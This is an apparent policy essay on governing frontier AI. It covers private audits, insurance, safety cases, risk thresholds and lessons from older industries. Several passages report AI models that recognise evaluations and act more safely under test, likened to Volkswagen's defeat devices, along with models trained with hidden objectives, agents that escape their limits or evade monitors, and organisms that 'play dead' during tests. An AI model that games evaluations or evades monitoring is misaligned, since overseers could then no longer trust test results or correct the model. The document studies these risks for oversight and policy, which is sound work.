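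The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from a think tank that favours free markets, says existing law might penalise companies that break their promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that publicly promised an outside audit and never held one might face a case. This would work well for a missing audit or board committee, but badly for the promise of "robust" controls, because the company could dispute what the word means. Cato also praises the companies' freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence, but the experiment in Gujarat suggests that this freedom is a weakness.

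The accord's most important provision may be the signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for companies to slow down together, but warned that such an agreement might break antitrust law and that the government would need to grant a narrow exemption. A plaintiff has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, claiming that they agreed to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's sentence on meetings could serve as the exemption.

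That seems optimistic, because a one-page document signed at the White House does not widen the limited protection that Congress has given standards bodies, though it might discourage the government from suing. Companies face little legal risk in discussing how to test for a dangerous capability. An agreement on when to release their models would carry far more, and it would also do the most to slow a race. The accord says that lawmakers might eventually turn its four steps into law, which would at least settle who has to comply.

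### Proposals for private audits

All these arrangements need competent auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes how they could work. Auditors would have access to confidential information and would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They would check the company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The audits would cover the risks of misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

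Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the audited company is.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly tests of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
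| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across more of the company's systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale shows that in early 2026 no auditor could rule out significant deception by a frontier developer, even one that cooperated. A certificate that left out the level would hide this limit from readers.

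Several of the proposals address faults that undermined audits in other industries. To avoid the outdated certificates of the Common Criteria, an audit report would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stopped being true, for instance because the company had changed the model. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they had audited. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

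The proposal is less definite about how auditors should be paid. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't require any particular one. Assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a central fund have the best experimental support. Many of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that evaluate AI models or promote auditing, and would gain from more demand for audits. Their admission that the upper two levels are out of reach is more believable because it doesn't help them sell audits.

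Companies have begun to offer the kind of access that level 2 would need. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. An evaluator who works inside the company can see decisions that never appear in a report. But the company can presumably end the arrangement, and working closely with staff every day can make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass them.

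### Insurance and AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with safety checks, as Hartford did for boilers. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks a company's controls, and testers try to make its agent misbehave, with repeat tests during the year. The start-up updates the standard every three months, far more often than ISO could.

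The start-up led *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with contributors from insurers, universities and AI developers. Trout and colleagues expect standards to help insurers decide whom to cover, and they point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but Trout and colleagues think this will fail for AI agents, because the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so past claims soon relate to a different product. Insurers would instead test an agent before covering it and use the result to set the price.

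Most insurers are not yet doing this. Much of the risk falls under ordinary business policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, so insurers haven't priced it. Those that don't know they carry the risk can't reward customers for reducing it. In a survey at the Lloyd's insurance market, nearly half of underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported mature controls over autonomous agents.

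Insurance also works badly when many customers make claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $1 million, and each customer has a 1 percent chance of a claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million that year. If the failures are independent, it will very rarely see more than 20 claims. But if 300 customers use the same model and one flaw makes all their agents fail, it owes $300 million. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, and they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from a failure at one of these suppliers.

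A standard like AIUC-1 is therefore most promising for problems such as a customer service agent leaking data or offering refunds it shouldn't. Most buyers of the insurance are businesses that use or sell agents built on someone else's model, while the largest dangers lie with the developers of those models. For weapons, infrastructure collapse and loss of control, Trout and colleagues look to special arrangements such as government guarantees and a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. A mutual could require its members to meet a common standard, as the nuclear operators' insurer requires membership of INPO. The developers would first have to agree on the standard and agree to pay for one another's accidents.

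## How far the precedents transfer to frontier AI

Many proposals for governing frontier AI borrow from older industries. Demis Hassabis named FINRA, which regulates brokers, as one model for his standards body. The proposed mutual insurer copies the nuclear operators' mutual insurer, and company safety frameworks use graded safeguards like those of biology laboratories. Borrowing a model makes sense only if frontier AI meets the conditions that the original depended on.

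### Studies that compare AI with older technologies

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, offered to pay for case studies of standards that protect public welfare. Standards usually take a long time to form and spread, and he hoped that people working on AI could move faster by learning from earlier efforts. He wanted examples of high-stakes standards, audits that require judgement, and voluntary schemes that later shaped the law, including both failures and successes. The public list has 40 entries, ranging from reactor safety, drug trials and bank capital to fair trade, doping controls in boxing and Apollo 11's precautions against germs from the moon.

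Each study had a basic budget of up to 50 hours, and its author did not have to be a specialist. Karnofsky released the list a year after his call, without the general reflections he had hoped to write. The studies are a good source of mechanisms to examine, but they don't share a method or estimate how often such standards succeed.

RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It considers whether each technology threatened safety, had both civilian and military uses, had high barriers to entry, and involved physical assets that a government could control. None of the four matched AI completely.

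For the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Marta Ziosi and others compared company safety frameworks with international risk standards. The frameworks name particular dangers, and some provide for incident reports and outside testing, which general risk standards rarely cover. The standards require a company to justify its risk limits and connect them to the likelihood and severity of harm, which the frameworks often fail to do.

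*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) builds on that comparison. It distinguishes three kinds of problem: questions that science hasn't answered, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and companies' failures to do what experts already agree on. Copying an older industry helps most with the third kind, but it can't answer the open scientific questions.

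The same distinction matters for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored no company above 35 percent. Its criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and it attributes the low scores to AI risk management being a young field. Companies may also have lost some marks because nobody yet knows how to meet certain criteria for AI.

An international panel of AI experts became more hopeful about borrowing safety methods from other fields. Its *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that many existing methods did not apply directly to highly capable models, or that their effectiveness was not well studied. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated that strategies from other fields can be applied, and listed audits, redundant defences and safety margins. The two statements can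 both be true, because a company can apply a method long before anyone knows whether it works.

Expert surveys have the same limit, since they show which practices informed people would try but not which have worked. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices. Of the 51 who replied, 98 percent supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts the following year and found the strongest support for incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessments. Outside audits had strong support in both surveys, yet they made no measurable difference when the chemical industry added them to Responsible Care.

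### How the choice of analogy can settle the answer

Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A joint statement published by Mozilla recommended openness, in the tradition of the internet. Others have called for a pause like the one biologists observed in 1974. Each proposal depends mostly on the comparison chosen, with people who liken AI to a bomb wanting states to control it and people who liken it to the internet wanting everyone to have it.

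Vermeer's advice therefore depends on the kind of AI. Nuclear-style international controls might suit AI that threatens broad harm, needs great resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The internet's looser governance might suit AI that poses little risk. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering may be a better guide. This advice is hard to apply because people disagree about which description is right, and one model may fit several of them at different times. For example, a model can need a billion-dollar data centre to train but only an ordinary server to run once published.

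Comparing AI with another technology also requires choosing which part of that technology's history to use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works and found that they drew on nuclear history for four problems: governing a technology early, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with power reactors rather than weapons, because critics object that weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and discrete catastrophes. The comparison also depends on the date chosen. Vermeer's table lists genetic engineering as having no military use, based on policy at the time of the Asilomar conference, although the Soviet Union was then setting up a programme to make weapons with it.

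An institution's survival is also poor evidence that its design was the best. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that states adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof.

Researchers disagree about how closely to follow the precedents. Kierans and colleagues describe one group that would apply existing control systems to AI with minor changes. Another group has tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine learning, and found that they reveal real hazards but need continuous monitoring after release. Others would match each tool to the kind of harm it handles best. This last approach fits the case histories better than a single analogy does, because boilers, banks and DNA suppliers needed different things from their standards. It also requires checking each condition for success separately.

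### A hazard that someone can measure

Boiler inspectors could measure pressure, and auditors in Gujarat could weigh the dust in a chimney. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors went further and set limits on risk itself. Besides the one-in-a-billion limit for American aircraft, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a British limit for nuclear plants. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

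AI companies mostly set limits on a model's capabilities. Koessler and colleagues consider a limit on risk more principled, because a capability matters only through the harm it may lead to. But that harm is hard to estimate. Suppose ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and a new model raises that chance to 2 percent. The model then adds 0.1 expected attacks a year. If instead the number of groups could be anywhere from one to 100, and the model could add anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percentage points to each group's chance, the estimate ranges from 0.001 to 10. With a limit in the middle of that range, whether the model was permitted would depend on which estimate the company chose.

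Companies would have a reason to prefer low estimates of risk, as German banks did when they estimated their own borrowers' default rates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend an indirect method for now. A company or regulator decides how much risk is tolerable, works out roughly which capabilities would exceed it, and uses those capabilities as the main trigger for safeguards. Because the capability limit is derived from a stated risk limit, outsiders can criticise the reasoning behind it, even if the risk estimates are poor.

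Defenders of numerical limits can point out that aviation regulators can't observe a one-in-a-billion failure either. Regulators fill that gap partly with process standards for software, but aircraft engineers also know how often many individual parts fail and how those failures combine. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so engineers have much less to base a calculation on.

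### The dispute over safety cases

A developer can be required to argue that a risk is acceptable even when nobody can calculate it. British nuclear regulators formally introduced this kind of argument, called a safety case, in 1965, and it has since spread to other dangerous industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers use it too. A developer would present the argument and its evidence, along with a safety objective and the conditions under which the argument holds, and a reviewer would look for gaps.

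The main argument for safety cases is their flexibility. A fixed list of tests may be wrong for next year's model, whereas a safety case lets the developer choose the evidence that suits each system. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, since the system counts as unsafe until the developer successfully argues that it is safe.

Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in the older industries. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics say that they create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review. Nobody yet knows how to make an adequate safety case for much more dangerous models. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective that a system should have at most a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Supporting that figure from experience alone,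 at the usual 95 percent confidence, would require about 30 million system-years without such an event.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aerospace, engineers begin the safety case with the first design decisions and maintain it until the system is retired. The argument that an engine is safe rests on how they reduced its hazards throughout development, as well as on the final tests. Safety cases for AI tend to start with a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing too dangerous.

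This objection weakens the appeal to precedent. If safety cases succeeded because engineers used them to change designs, we can infer little from their record about a document written just before release. Feakins and colleagues would have the safety case cover training, for instance by asking whether a developer could change the training data or methods to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. They fear that the alternative is "paper safety", in which the document is used only to approve a decision already made.

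Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers who make a proper safety case collect evidence from the start of development. This answers the objection when safety cases are done properly, but a developer under pressure may still start with the conclusion and look for evidence to support it.

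Even a good through-life process depends on knowing which design choices reduce the hazard. Engineers can trace a turbine blade's strength to its shape and alloy, but AI developers often can't predict how their choices of data and training will affect a model's behaviour. Safety cases are therefore a good way to organise and challenge evidence about AI, but they do little to make up for missing evidence. A regulator could make the method much stronger by banning the sale of any system without a convincing case, though it would have to withstand the developer's objections.

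### Small failures to learn from

Safety standards improve when people can find out what the standards failed to prevent. Western steamboats exploded often enough for investigators to see that many of the explosions happened near docks. Airlines learn from accidents and near misses, and car safety researchers have decades of crashes to study.

For loss of control, AI now partly meets this condition. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 harmed real organisations, but they were small enough for the companies to investigate and change their controls. A shared definition of near misses could add more cases. In 2024 Vermeer wrote that descriptions of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear war scenarios. Incidents since then have made at least the early steps of such a scenario concrete.

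Small failures are a poor source of data on the risk of biological weapons, because the relevant failures would be attempted attacks in which a model helped, and waiting for enough of them to compile statistics would be unacceptable. Developers can record suspicious requests, but most people who ask about a pathogen are probably students or scientists, and a careful attacker will try to resemble them.

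Companies can also draw the wrong conclusions from small failures. BP's injury rate fell before the Texas City explosion, but it was a poor measure of how safe the company's processes were. Similarly, if an AI agent leaves obvious traces, a company may respond by building monitors that a more capable agent can avoid.

AI researchers have one advantage over reactor engineers in that they can create failures on purpose at modest cost. They do this by training a "model organism", a model with a known fault. Marks and colleagues, for example, trained a model with a hidden objective. But failures in use remain the best way to discover faults that nobody has imagined.

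### Tests that predict harm

Drivers were much more likely to survive in cars with good crash-test ratings. But a vehicle test can fail completely if the vehicle behaves differently in the laboratory than on the road. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The accusation covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

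American law calls such software a defeat device. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to an AI system if something in the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use, the system changes its behaviour in response without disclosing this, and the change improves its test result.

If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, its safety score can be much too high. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 80 percent otherwise. If it recognises nine tests in ten and never mistakes real use for a test, it will refuse about 97 percent of dangerous requests in testing. The developer will report a failure rate of about 3 percent, while the rate in real use will be 20 percent.

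Current models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Because the models were asked, these scores don't show that a model would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

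A model may recognize a test without saying so, which makes checking for such remarks an unreliable safeguard. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from Britain's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When researchers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of tests, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

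Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals to suppress its stated awareness of tests. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites work in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. The 3 percent in the example above is therefore a possibility auditors have to rule out, not a typical error.

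In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Any standard that relies on tests should allow an auditor to report that they could not make an assessment, and should specify whether the developer may still release the model.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed their software to detect tests, but an AI model may learn during training to recognize tests without any engineer intending it. Investigators therefore can't count on finding an instruction in the code or a person who knows about the behavior. *AI Deception* (2023) recounts an early case involving much simpler programs, in which researchers tried to remove digital organisms that copied themselves too quickly. The organisms evolved to "play dead" during the test and continued to multiply outside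 it.

The car industry's remedy partly transfers to AI. Independent researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The EPA then announced that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices (Vehicle Service Pros, *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, 2015). AI auditors could compare a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. Ferrara suggests changing one cue at a time, such as who appears to be asking or whether anyone seems to be watching, to see which change alters the model's behaviour. This should work for common faults. But a car emits exhaust on every trip, while a model's most dangerous behaviour may require a rare opportunity that no auditor would really give it.

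### Slow change

A reactor built to a standard may run for decades. Frontier models change while the committee is meeting. In METR's measurements, the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need, has recently doubled about every four months. If a committee takes three years over a standard, that is

36 ÷ 4 = 9 doublings, or a 512-fold increase.

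On this trend, an agent that could complete one-hour tasks at the first meeting would complete tasks that take about 13 working weeks by the time the standard appeared. IEC's review periods can last from three to 12 years, so the text might stay in force long after that.

The calculation shows how much this technology could change in three years, but it isn't a forecast of danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software and related work with clear answers, and an agent that succeeds half the time is far from reliable. Longer tasks aren't necessarily more harmful. METR has also warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the later doublings extend the trend beyond what anyone can check. With a doubling time of seven months, close to METR's average since 2019, the length of tasks agents can complete would grow about 35-fold in three years. That would still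 make a standard obsolete if it listed the particular tasks an agent must fail.

Supporters of standards reply that most requirements don't depend on task length. Duties to test before release, to give an agent only the access it needs, and to report an incident within two days apply to stronger models as well as weaker ones. Governments can also issue guidance faster than ISO. The American agencies produced their ten practices on AI agents in about five months. At the trend rate, task length would grow by a factor of 2.4 in that time.

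Process standards also become outdated when products change so much that the same procedure no longer fits them. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 from 2023, mainly address narrow-purpose systems. Safety standards start from a product's intended use and users. That is a reasonable starting point for software that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse it.

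A sensible approach would put lasting duties in the formal standard, and tests and capability limits in an annex that a small expert group could revise every few months. Similarly, the American software insurer behind AIUC-1 updates its standard each quarter. The expert group would need rules against capture, because quick revisions give outsiders little time to object.

### A few firms with a shared fate and a regulator behind them

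After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies policed one another because they all feared another accident. Frontier AI also has few developers, and the public knows their names. An incident involving one developer can affect the others. Australia's plan followed an incident involving an OpenAI agent, but it would impose duties on every frontier developer in the country.

AI developers compete far more directly than the utilities did in 1979, when most utilities sold electricity in their own territories and could not take a failing neighbour's customers. An AI company can gain when a rival pauses or loses its customers' trust, so it has less reason to help that rival improve.

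Biologists' experience shows that a small professional community is not enough either. Vermeer attributes the success of the recombinant DNA moratorium to shared norms among a fairly small group of researchers and a narrow technical question. Decades later, a scientist in China created the first gene-edited babies despite existing policies and public warnings, and colleagues who knew did not stop him. When other scientists then called for a moratorium on editing embryos for clinical use, leading researchers disagreed. The commercial stakes were higher than they had been for recombinant DNA, more groups had an interest, and the argument was about ethics as well as safety. Frontier AI looks more like this later case. Vermeer notes that AI developers, including many who had signed a 2023 call for a pause, promptly ignored it.

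Self-regulatory groups need an outside authority that can punish members who stop cooperating. The nuclear regulator did this for INPO, and the SEC does it for FINRA. The European Commission could now do it for AI developers that sell in Europe, but the planned American standards authority has no such support.

### Borders and openly released models

In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Governments helped limit this spread mainly by controlling physical things: fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. They were much less successful at keeping knowledge secret.

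Encryption is the less encouraging precedent. The United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption but couldn't stop people from sharing the algorithms and free software. Free-speech protections made the controls legally doubtful, and companies objected that the rules harmed American business. Vermeer warns against relying on control over software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

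Training a frontier AI model requires large quantities of advanced chips, which governments can track and restrict. But once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall it. A standard can therefore govern what a developer does before releasing an open model, but it can do little to control the model afterwards.

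Market access gives standards some reach abroad. A foreign developer that wants European customers has to obey European law, much as an airline may need a safety audit to attract partners. Standards enforced this way don't bind a state laboratory or a developer content with its home market, and in the race model a few such outsiders can undo the benefit.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 paper on government testing bodies, proposes widening participation through three groups that could work in parallel: one of countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, one that includes both the United States and China, and one open to every country. Like-minded countries would probably agree sooner, but an agreement that included China would cover more of the important developers.

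### Prevention and mitigation compared

Preventive standards depend more than shutdown standards on things nobody can yet measure. An evaluator trying to keep a dangerous model from release has to predict what it could do in the hands of millions of users, whereas an auditor can check a shutdown system by ordering a shutdown and timing it. The auditor doesn't need to know why an AI agent might go wrong, just as portable pumps at American reactors can help whether a flood or an earthquake disabled the permanent ones.

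Mitigation also has limits. An agent might tamper with its monitors, and nobody can shut down every copy of a published model or take back weapon instructions that an attacker has already learned. In these cases, a preventive standard has to work the first time. The ratings below are judgements about how far each condition holds for frontier AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Preventive standards | Mitigative standards |
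|---|---|---|
| A measurable hazard | Poor: developers can test capabilities but can't reliably turn the results into a probability of disaster | Partial: auditors can time a shutdown or test access limits without knowing that probability |
| Small failures to learn from | Partial for loss of control, poor for biological weapons | Good for agents that escape their limits, poor for biological weapons |
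| A test that predicts harm | Poor to partial: models may recognise tests, and the effect on their behaviour is uncertain | Partial: drills can test shutdown and network controls, but a capable agent may evade monitoring |
| Slow change | Poor for fixed capability limits, partial for duties to test | Partial: shutdown, logging and reporting duties last longer than the tools that carry them out |
| A few visible firms with a shared fate | Partial: firms are few, but delaying a release helps rivals | Partial to good: firms can share lessons from incidents without delaying a release |
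| A regulator behind the standard | Partial: strong powers in the EU, little elsewhere | Partial: the same powers apply, and failures after an incident are easier to prove |
| Reach across borders and to open models | Partial before release, through chips and market access; poor for developers that need neither | Poor once weights are public, partial for models that a company runs itself |
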